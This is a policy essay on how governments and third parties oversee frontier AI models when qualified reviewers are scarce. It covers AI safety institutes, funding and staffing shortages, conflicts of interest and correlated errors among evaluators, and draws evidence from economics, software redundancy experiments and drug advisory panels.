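# Independent oversight of AI when qualified people are scarce

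## The people who check advanced AI and the jobs they combine

Independent oversight of AI means someone other than the maker judges whether an advanced AI system is safe enough to release and keep in use. Few people understand these systems well enough to do this, and many of them have worked for the companies under review, taken their money or held their shares.

Four kinds of organisation are involved in checking advanced AI. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build general-purpose models that are among the most capable of the day, and run the earliest tests on them. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests those models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain founded its own, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri,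 2026) counts ten other countries with something similar. A regulator, such as the European Union's AI Office, makes legally binding demands. A third-party evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, is separate from both developers and government, and tests models or reviews developers' safety claims.

### Who can compel whom

Most of this checking is voluntary. The British institute tests leading models before release, but no law requires companies to provide them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an arrangement that depends on the labs' goodwill. Goodwill is harder to keep while others call for regulation, a "delicate path" that Taylor (2026) describes in *The UK's AI Security Institute*. Even with that goodwill, the institute's researchers get no information about how developers train their top models, according to a New York Times report reprinted as The Star's *Inside the British lab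 hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In *About*, however, the AI Security Institute claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches. Both accounts may be true if each company decides what to show.

The American counterpart is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and until recently was called CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Companies submit their models voluntarily, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

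The EU's AI Office is different because it enforces a law, the AI Act, and can fine companies that break it. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The code's safety chapter, drafted by independent experts and reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies would come under its strictest duties.

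The US government can also compel a developer to act, though not through its testers. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on Anthropic four days after it launched its model Fable, and the company had to withdraw Fable and a related model, Mythos. According to Fortune (2026), this began when Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, phoned the Treasury Secretary to say that his team had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. CAISI, the government's testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department and seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that July that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier developers to engage a private auditor licensed by CAISI, but not to act on the auditor's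 recommendations.

### Money, posts and people

The figures point to at least three separate shortages, though writers on AI policy tend to speak of one "talent shortage". The figures in the table come from the bodies themselves, from the think tank IFP, which has costed CAISSI's duties, and from the press, including Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025.

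| Body | Money | Staff | Top of ordinary technical pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | $10m a year from Congress; about $15m in 2026 with a loan | Under a third of the UK institute's | About $195,000 on the standard federal scale | Transformer, IFP |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £66m a year, about $89m | About 250 in August 2025, some 90 of them technical; over 100 technical by mid-2026 | £145,000, about $195,000 | AI Security Institute, Transformer, The Star |
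| AI Office (EU) | €46.5m, about $55m, period not given | Over 125 in autumn 2025, for the whole office | $120,000, lightly taxed | Transformer |

By comparison, technical staff at the top AI companies easily earn seven-figure packages, and a few have had offers in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore also have institutes. Their budgets and headcounts are harder to find, but they probably have less money and fewer staff than the British institute, which is among the largest and best funded anywhere.

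CAISSI is short of money. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and that doing everything the administration has asked of it would cost $84 million. The higher figure deserves some caution because IFP is arguing for a bigger budget, but IFP based its estimate on staffing at comparable bodies. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors legislation on the centre, told FedScoop that it needs close to $100 million. The administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, which would pay for the minimal version (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). A separate House bill would authorise $20 million, which is less than the minimal version would cost. In October, Britain announced a further £120 million for its institute (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against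 AI risks*).

A shortage of posts is a separate problem from a shortage of qualified people. In December 2025 CAISI was seeking outside experts through NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. By 30 September 2026 its careers page listed six teams, from cyber to chemistry and biology, but none was hiring. The AI Security Institute in London had eight listings on its job board in October, but at least four only invited expressions of interest.

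The EU's AI Office struggled to hire enough people to enforce the AI Act. In autumn 2025 it still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. Hiring took months, and candidates accepted other offers while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small. CAISI also restricts hiring, to US citizens, while the British institute can employ people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. At least two officials left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025, which did not reduce the overall shortage. The code's drafters wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole.

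Congress could end the first shortage with one vote, and an agency head with a budget could end the second. The third takes years of training to fix, unless a government recruits from the developers. Britain recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by using headhunters, making trips to California and paying well above civil service norms. The code's drafters cite this as the model for Brussels. They are probably right about recruitment, but staff hired this way will test their former employers' products.

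### The American centre in 2026

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had lost two directors within months and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of CAISSI in April after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted about three months. The Commerce Department told CyberScoop only that Fall was stepping down, but Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman writing to Lutnick in August, cited press reports that the White House had forced out both men. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting director of CAISSI while continuing to oversee it. Turnover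 alone proves little, since the British institute also changed leaders in 2026. Its present directors wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

In June, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put a new executive order into effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties were uneasy. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, argued in a letter that more research from the centre would help American developers. The centre and the British institute still released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July, and part of Khanna's complaint was narrower, that evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The White House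 also finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

On paper, CAISSI reports directly to NIST's director, but two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a more specific account from the news site The Information, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, its science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. The two accounts differ in detail and rest largely on unnamed people,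 but both describe a shift in reporting towards the White House.

Critics worry that the White House will politicise judgments on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that someone will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others reply that closeness to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

The reply has some merit. CAISSI was at arm's length when officials blocked Fable, and its tests had little influence. Even an independent evaluator can't protect anyone if officials don't consult it. The argument about money is weaker. Kratsios has backed more resources for the centre, but the administration had asked for the increase to $28 million before the autumn move. His own office receives only $8.0 million a year, according to the House Science Committee (2026), so new funds would still have to come from elsewhere. Overall,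 the critics have the stronger case because CAISSI has stopped publishing its reviews. Outsiders can no longer compare its findings with what the White House did about them, or tell whether anyone has softened a finding.

### Jobs that sit with the same people

Because so few people and organizations can oversee advanced AI, each ends up with several jobs, and some of those jobs ought to serve as checks on one another.

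The clearest case is a developer that tests its own models. Under the EU code, a developer defines its own levels of risk, runs the evaluations, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reports the result to the AI Office. In the United States, President Trump asked companies in September for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. Government institutes can also come to test work they contributed to. The red team at Britain's AI Security Institute attacks a model's safeguards and tells the company which ones failed. The company fixes them, and the team may later test the fixes. Xander Davies, who leads the team, says companies strengthen their systems "with us". This work is useful, but after a few rounds the team is partly judging safeguards it helped to design. The institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind,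 whose models it tests.

Some of the people and bodies that judge AI also give advice on it. Jade Leung was the British institute's chief technology officer while she advised the Prime Minister on AI. Since September she has been its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Ministers who want a second opinion on the institute's findings will need to ask someone else. In Brussels, the code's drafters want the AI Office to give companies continuing guidance on how to comply. If a company follows that guidance and the result is bad, the office will have to find fault with its own advice before it can fine anyone. CAISSI also has a promotional job. NIST's budget request justifies the extra $17 million partly by America's "technological and marketplace dominance".

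Former employees evaluate their old employers' products. Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and the British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. In July CAISSI's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Some have cut their ties at real cost. The British institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold an early stake in Anthropic after he joined.

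Funding can come from the companies under review. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British government laboratory on biosecurity, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The EPIC Act, a bill in Congress, would set up a foundation through which industry could support parts of NIST, including CAISI. IFP recommends it as a way to close the funding gap, and it might well work.

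Vendors write the tests. In October Scale AI, which builds testing and evaluation infrastructure for governments and businesses, released DualChem, the first benchmark (a standardised test for AI models) from a research agreement it signed with CAISSI in February 2025. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and it measures how much a model would help a novice and where its safeguards fall short. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject and Scale supplied the capacity to build the test. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They answered correctly about half the time, and the best did so about two-thirds of the time. The models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

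That is a worthwhile finding, and a centre with CAISSI's budget might not have produced it alone. But Scale wrote the questions, ran the models and announced the scores, and it has told the government that it could build such tests "over and over again" in other fields. Scale has good reason to keep the questions private, since models do better on tests they have already seen, but this also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, says that analysis and policy decisions must stay with the government. That is the right division of labour as long as the government has enough chemists and engineers to question what it receives.

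### Three people and all the safety roles

A small developer can have most of these overlaps at once. In a company with three people working on safety, one might design the safeguards and, because she knows them best, also write the tests for them. Another might run the computers, control access to the model and keep the logs that would show misuse of that access. The third might be a founder who approves releases and also has to raise the next round of investment. The checks can fail even if all three are careful and honest. When the designer tests her own safeguards, she will tend to miss the attacks she did not think of while designing them, and the person who keeps the logs is also the one best placed to alter them.

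The EU code gives some idea of the work to be divided: defining levels of risk, evaluating the model, building mitigations, judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, tracking serious incidents and handling security. In a team of three, at least one person would have to do more than one of these six jobs.

Most companies of this size fall outside the code's strictest duties for now, but that may change soon. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, and the code's drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed that threshold within a few years. The code allows small firms to comply in simpler ways, including exemption from some reporting. This saves a three-person team a lot of paperwork, but the reports are also one of the few places where an outsider would see who had checked whom.

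## What makes a check independent

A check is independent when its result depends on the evidence, and not on what the developer under review or anyone else with a stake wants. One way to test this is to ask whether an evaluator who cleared a model would still have cleared it if the developer had hoped for a bad report. If so, the developer's wishes did not affect the finding.

Nobody can run that test on a real reviewer, so auditors also ask for independence in appearance, which means that an outsider who knows all of the reviewer's ties should have no good reason to doubt the finding. A scrupulous tester who owns shares in the developer may be independent in fact, but outsiders can't tell her apart from an unscrupulous one.

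### Five parts that can fail separately

A reviewer can have four of the following kinds of independence and still lack the fifth.

Organisational independence depends on who appoints the reviewer, who can dismiss them and who receives their report. A company's internal testing team lacks it if the team answers to the executive who sets the launch date. Independence also has to be judged against each interested party. CAISSI, for example, is separate from every AI developer but not from the White House.

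Financial independence is about fees, salaries, grants and shares. Personal independence is about friends, former colleagues and the jobs a reviewer hopes to get.

Intellectual independence means reviewers reach their judgment by their own methods. A reviewer lacks it if they helped design the safeguard under review, or if they learned to test models from its designer, even if no money or friendship connects the two.

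Informational independence means that the reviewer can see evidence the developer did not select. Its absence is easy to overlook because it doesn't show up in a reviewer's finances or work history. Suppose a developer gives an outside team two weeks with a model and a folder of test results. The team may be honest and unpaid, with no previous ties to the company, and still approve the model because its worst results were not in the folder.

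Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. They want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of validating the company's. They also propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and think the top two are not yet feasible. Several of them have a stake in this because they work for evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, that would benefit from deeper access. But their low rating of current practice is consistent with the British institute's reported lack of information about training.

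### The auditors' list of threats

Accountants have spent decades working out what can compromise a reviewer. The board that sets the profession's international ethics standards lists five threats (IESBA, 2024).

| Threat | How it works | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The reviewer stands to gain from a particular finding | A government tester hopes that the developer under review will hire her |
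| Self-review | The reviewer judges their own earlier work | A red team advises a company on a safeguard, then tests the repaired version |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the reviewer too trusting | An evaluator accepts an old colleague's explanation of an odd result without rerunning the test |
| Advocacy | The reviewer has promoted the interests of the party under review | A government centre promotes its country's models abroad and also rates their safety |
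| Intimidation | Pressure, real or perceived, deters the reviewer from an honest finding | A developer hints that it will stop sharing models after a harsh report |

De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) note in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a firm can win over officials without bribing them, by promising lucrative jobs to the lenient ones. In AI, a job is the likelier inducement because companies pay more than governments, and the promise can be unspoken.

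Intimidation is also easier in AI than in accounting. A listed company can replace an auditor it dislikes, but the law requires it to hire another, whereas a developer that shares its models voluntarily can stop sharing them.

Accountants do not treat every threat as disqualifying. The Institute of Financial Accountants' *Code of Ethics* (2020) describes safeguards as actions that reduce a threat to an acceptable level. This approach is sensible in a field where disqualifying everyone with a tie might leave nobody. But all five threats concern a reviewer's loyalties, interests or fears, so the list omits the case of two honest strangers who overlook the same fault because they learned the same methods.

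### Competence, neutrality and transparency

Independence is easy to confuse with other good qualities in a reviewer, the most important of which is competence. The accountants' code, as set out in the International Federation of Accountants' *The Restructured Code*, lists objectivity and professional competence as separate principles. A retired judge with no ties to the industry would be independent but would probably not notice that a model helps people make pathogens, while the engineer who built the model's safeguards might find the problem in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues ask for both qualities and suggest that organisations lacking some of the expertise form consortia or subcontract.

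A reviewer can be independent without being neutral. Someone who has argued for years that AI is dangerous has a prior view, but she is independent if nobody with a stake can influence what she reports. Partisans can even be useful. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, describes a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which an official can look for evidence in favour of either of two projects and earns a reward only if the government picks one. Once he has found evidence for one project, he has no reason to look for evidence for the other, because finding it would produce a stalemate and he would lose the reward. If two officials are each assigned a different project, both will keep looking. For AI, this suggests paying one team to argue that a model is safe and another to argue that it isn't, provided the teams don't collude.

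Transparency lets outsiders see a developer's work, but it cannot replace an independent reviewer because, as Brundage and colleagues argue, many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. A developer could publish 200 pages of test results and still leave most readers unable to tell whether the tests were any good. A secret review can also be independent, but outsiders have to take its independence on trust.

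### The argument for a separate checker

The case for a separate checker rests on four premises: the public cannot judge a model's safety for itself; the developer gains from a favourable verdict, while the checker does not; the checker can find faults that the developer's staff missed; and someone with power will act on the finding.

A shortage of experts makes the public more dependent on others. A ministry without its own machine-learning engineers has to trust someone else's account even of evidence that such engineers could inspect directly.

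Developers generally gain from favourable verdicts, since every week of delay costs them revenue. But a disaster would hurt them too, which gives their own testers some reason to be honest. Scarcity may help a little, because an engineer with rare skills can resign over a bad decision at less risk.

The premise that the checker gains nothing is much weaker. The economist Tirole explains why in his working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). He considers a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. In his example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived. An inspector examines a sample and tells the owner how many were faulty.

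If the owner can observe every payment, she can solve the problem by paying the inspector a fixed wage, which gives him no reason to lie, and tying the worker's pay to the report. But if the worker and the inspector can make deals she cannot see, the worker will offer the inspector something to leave out faults, because each reported fault costs the worker money. The inspector loses nothing by agreeing, so the owner learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire him.

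Tirole acknowledges that this is an extreme case. If the owner later learns something about the true quality of the parts, perhaps from customers' complaints, she can make the inspector's pay depend on what she learns. An AI institute could do something similar for common failures by comparing an evaluator's reports with later incidents, but this would not work for a catastrophe that happens once.

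Tirole's hidden payments are rarely cash, because cash leaves evidence. Workers avoid making trouble for a foreman who covers for them. Defence contractors hire officials they have dealt with, and can always say they hired them for their talent. AI developers could say the same about their own hires and would often be telling the truth, which makes such a payment very hard to identify. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a variant in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. An evaluator might, for example, agree to leave a model's cyber abilities out of a test, and every statement in the resulting report could still be true.

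Nobody can enforce collusive deals in court, so they depend on people meeting again and returning favours. Tirole therefore recommends short relationships and outsiders such as independent auditors, though he warns that this isn't "fool-proof". A scarcity of qualified people undermines this remedy. If only a few hundred people do this work, a regulator can hire an evaluator for a single contract, but the evaluator's staff will keep meeting the developer's staff at conferences and in job interviews.

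Oversight depends on someone acting on the checker's findings, which may not happen even if the checker is independent. It seems not to have happened when officials blocked Fable, and more experts would not have solved that problem.

### Splitting the job between two checkers

A government might appoint two checkers if one can be bribed. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that this can help even when both regulators are self-interested. Segregation of duties applies a similar idea to the staff of a single organisation.

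In the model, a monopoly wants to hide how low its costs are so that the government will pay it more. Two sources of information each sometimes reveal the low cost and sometimes reveal nothing. If a single regulator holds both sources, the firm can pay that regulator to report nothing. If two regulators hold one source each, neither can promise what the other will report. Laffont explains that a regulator who reports honestly makes it harder, or impossible, for the other to collude with the firm, and that the government can take advantage of their lack of coordination. An AI equivalent would be to give one body access to the AI model and another the records of how people misuse it.

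Laffont acknowledges that the major weakness of such arguments is the assumption that regulators will not collude. If they collude perfectly, the government effectively has one regulator. The government can make collusion harder by controlling what each regulator knows. Laffont also warns against having supervisors supervise each other, because they can then easily trade favours. This is a reason for caution about having AI evaluators review one another's work.

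Splitting also requires more people. Writing about developing countries, Laffont advises starting with fairly centralised regulation of technical industries, perhaps shared among several countries, and dividing it once more staff are trained. Laffont and Meleu (2001), in *Separation of Powers and Development*, find that separation is worth more in developing countries than elsewhere, but that the same conditions make it more expensive to put in place. These are models of utilities and corruption, and Laffont calls his own attempt to draw advice from them "acrobatic", but the same dilemma applies to AI oversight. An institute with six biosecurity testers could divide them into two teams of three and find that neither team can run the full test.

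Two checkers can also help against honest mistakes. Laffont explains the probabilities, following work by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. Suppose each checker wrongly approves 20% of bad models and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones. Requiring both approvals lets through 4% of bad models (0.2 × 0.2) and 64% of good ones. Requiring only one lets through 36% of bad models and 96% of good ones. When the two error rates are equal, as they are here, requiring both approvals is better if the expected harm from bad releases exceeds the expected benefit from good ones. That is plausible for a model that could help someone make a weapon, but less so for a routine update.

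The 4% figure assumes that the two checkers' mistakes are unrelated. In a small field this is unlikely.

### When reviewers miss the same things

Correlated error is the tendency of reviewers with the same training, data or employer to miss the same things. It can happen even when every reviewer is honest. If everyone who tests models for dangerous chemistry knowledge learned from the same few papers, they will all tend to ask the questions in those papers.

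A standard formula from statistics shows what this costs when reviewers each give a score, such as an estimate of risk, and someone averages the scores. Let n be the number of reviewers and ρ (rho) the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If the reviewers are equally accurate, the effective number of independent reviewers is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

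Averaging reviewers' scores cancels out only the errors they don't share. If each score has an error variance of σ² and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n scores has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. This average is as precise as one from n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) reviewers whose errors are uncorrelated.

Five reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent reviewers. A hundred such reviewers are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than 2. If the correlation is 0.2, five reviewers are worth about 2.8. An institute with five reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 would therefore gain much more from lowering the correlation to 0.2 than from hiring another 95 like them.

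Finding faults requires a different calculation, because one reviewer who spots a fault may be enough. If three reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, all three miss a given fault with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a type of attack that none of them has heard of, all three miss the same 10% of faults. Each reviewer also misses one in nine of the remaining faults independently, so all three miss about another 0.1% of faults. Out of 1,000 faults, the three reviewers then miss about 101 instead of 8. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would catch only about one more.

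The best-known experiment on how much people's errors overlap in practice comes from software engineering. Some designers of safety-critical systems had hoped to gain reliability by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. With N programs whose errors are independent, the chance that the whole system fails shrinks roughly as the Nth power of one program's failure rate.

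In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs written by students, nine from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California at Irvine. The students all worked from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a heavily tested reference program.

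Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed at once. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of cases with joint failures would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software engineering. The difference is about 100 standard deviations.

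About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Having different teachers and campuses didn't prevent this, since in the preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Experience didn't prevent shared faults either, as the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes on the same parts.

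Supporters of the method objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating the work. Knight and Leveson had tested a single small problem, and they concluded only that redundancy may improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. When Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, failures again clustered, but majority votes among three programs still cut average failures by about two-thirds.

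Testing an AI model is more open-ended than writing a program to a specification, so the numbers don't transfer. The correlation of 0.5 used above is only an illustration. But the mechanism should transfer, and it may well be stronger in AI because many of the people who test frontier models have worked at the same few companies, whereas the students came from two universities.

### Two rivals from one lab

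Suppose five people leave a frontier developer's safety-testing team. Three start one evaluation company, two start another, and the companies compete fiercely for contracts. A regulator wants two independent opinions on the developer's new model, and no other company can do the work.

The two companies have separate owners and managers. They are also financially independent of the developer if the regulator pays them both and the founders have sold their shares in it. Their rivalry is useful because each has a reason to look for faults the other missed, so a developer that wanted to hide something would need both to cooperate. The personal ties are more worrying, because former colleagues can reach informal agreements and any of the five might want their old job back.

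The intellectual overlap is the hardest to fix. The founders built their first tests together and share an idea of what a dangerous model looks like. Competition gives them a reason to search harder, but not to search in new places.

If each company misses 20% of faults and half of those misses have a shared cause, the two together miss about 11%. The second company is therefore worth hiring, but two fully independent companies would miss only 4%.

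The regulator might do as well with someone less skilled. Suppose a security researcher who has never worked at a frontier developer misses half of all faults. If her misses are unrelated to those of the first company, the two together miss 10%, slightly fewer than the pair of expert companies. Her misses would not be completely unrelated, because some faults are hard for everyone, as Knight and Leveson's students found. Even so, a regulator could accept someone considerably less skilled if she looks in different places.

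If the two companies are the only choice, the regulator can give them different evidence to start from and require each to report before they compare notes. If both then approve the model, the regulator can reasonably conclude that the developer probably hadn't bought either company, but it has much less reason to conclude that the model is free of the kinds of fault their old team never thought to look for.

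## Experts who have a stake in what they review

A regulator that wants a model tested may have to choose between someone who understands it but has a stake in its maker and someone who has no stake but understands it less well.

Suppose an expert can find 80% of a model's dangerous faults and an amateur can find 30%. The expert owns shares in the developer and hides a quarter of what she finds. She still reports 60% of the faults, twice as many as the amateur, and would have to hide more than five-eighths of her findings for the amateur to be the better choice. But she is probably less useful than these invented numbers suggest, because a shareholder has most reason to hide the faults that would stop a release, so the missing quarter could include the worst ones.

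The choice therefore depends on how much more the expert sees and how much her stake distorts what she reports. Researchers have measured both for scientists who review grant applications. For experts who advise on drugs, they have mostly measured the distortion, and the results are less consistent.

### Grant reviewers who know the applicant's field

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, uses committees of working scientists to score grant applications. A reviewer from the applicant's own specialty can judge the work better, but may also want that specialty to get more money. The economist Danielle Li separates the two effects in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). Her 2013 working paper gives the details, though the published estimates may differ slightly.

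Li counted an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH bars an applicant's coauthors, advisers and colleagues from discussing the application or voting on it, so Li was mostly measuring intellectual closeness rather than friendship or financial ties.

To detect bias, Li needed to know how good the applications were, including the rejected ones. Scientists often apply for these large grants when the research is nearly finished, and publish it whether or not they get the money. Li therefore measured the quality of each application by the citations to articles that the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review.

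Reviewers also cite good scientists more often, which could look like favouritism. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting whom the same number of reviewers had cited, but with different numbers of permanent members among those reviewers. Permanent members serve four-year terms and do most of the initial scoring. They have scientific records similar to those of temporary members, but more influence. If applicants cited by more permanent members do better, the likely reason is the reviewers' influence and not the applicants' merit.

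Each additional permanent member close to an applicant raised her chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, or about 3%, from an average of 21.4%. After accounting for the quality of applications, Li attributed about 0.5 points of this to bias. An applicant would have to improve the quality of her application by a quarter of a standard deviation to gain as much.

Yet the committees also judged familiar work more accurately. An application whose articles would earn 100 more citations was 1.09 percentage points more likely to be funded if the applicant was close to a permanent member, compared with 0.67 points if she was close only to a temporary one. Weak applicants could even be worse off with a reviewer who knew their field well enough to see the weakness. Gallo (2016) likewise found that reviewers with more expertise tend to score more harshly.

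Li then recalculated the decisions on 93,558 applications as if the committees had treated close applicants like any others. About 2,500 decisions changed, and the funded projects would have produced 2–3% fewer publications and citations. So the conflicted experts did slightly more good than harm. In the published version, Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

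At the median NIH committee, a one-standard-deviation improvement in quality raised an application's chance of funding by about 6.3%, and ignoring closeness would have reduced this to 4.7%. The committees differed from one another by much more than that. At a committee in the 75th percentile the figure was 13.3%, while in the bottom quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to get funded. An AI institute might therefore gain more from finding out which of its panels judge well than from removing every reviewer who works in the developer's field. Finding this out would be harder than at NIH, because a panel that approves a dangerous model may not learn of its mistake for years.

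Li's estimate also omits people who never apply. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she warned that a field that looks like an old boys' club may put off newcomers. A small AI developer might similarly expect reviewers trained at the big companies to dismiss its unusual approach to safety.

In Li's model of a single reviewer, a committee should follow a biased expert's advice as long as the projects he recommends are, on average, better than the best alternative, which has value U. The reviewer gets a personal benefit, B, if a project in his own field wins, so he recommends any project in that field whose expected quality is above U − B. The committee knows about this bias and funds a project only if its expected quality is higher than U. If B is too large, the average quality of the projects he recommends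 falls below U, and the committee should ignore him however much he knows.

B is probably modest for most grant reviewers, but it could be enormous for an engineer who has most of her savings invested in the developer under review.

### How doctors with industry ties vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long taken advice from experts with financial ties to drug companies. It has more than 30 advisory panels of outside specialists, who discuss products in public and often vote on whether the agency should approve them. The agency makes the final decision.

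Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members of the drug panels cast between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, had odds of voting in its favour 1.49 times those of members with no ties. If members with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for a drug, members with ties only to its sponsor would have about a 60% chance. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were 4.97 times those of members with no ties, and the chance would be about 83%. But members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

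This suggests that a tester who has consulted for three AI developers may be a safer choice than one who has consulted only for the developer under review, because she depends less on pleasing any one of them. Ties to a competitor don't necessarily make people harsh. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, a 2006 article in the Journal of the American Medical Association, covered meetings from 2001 to 2004, in which members with ties to a competitor were about 20% more likely than others to vote for the drug. Perhaps people who work with drug companies become more sympathetic to drugs in general.

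The article also estimates that excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four, but would not have reversed any result.

In 2005, however, just after the period the article covers, a panel considered the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Conflicts may make no difference at dozens of ordinary meetings but still change the result of the one with the most at stake.

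Excluding experts who have conflicts of interest can also do damage. The FDA once held a meeting on whether a diabetes drug, muraglitazar, harmed the heart and blood vessels. No cardiologist took part, partly because the panel's only one had a conflict of interest. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, examined an act of Congress that in effect excluded conflicted members. Average expertise on the panels dropped sharply, according to their earlier working paper, and members became more likely to vote for approval. If the excluded members had been the lenient ones, approval votes should have become less likely. Cooper and Golec also found that the link between ties and approval votes was weakly positive on the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts and negative on a broader one.

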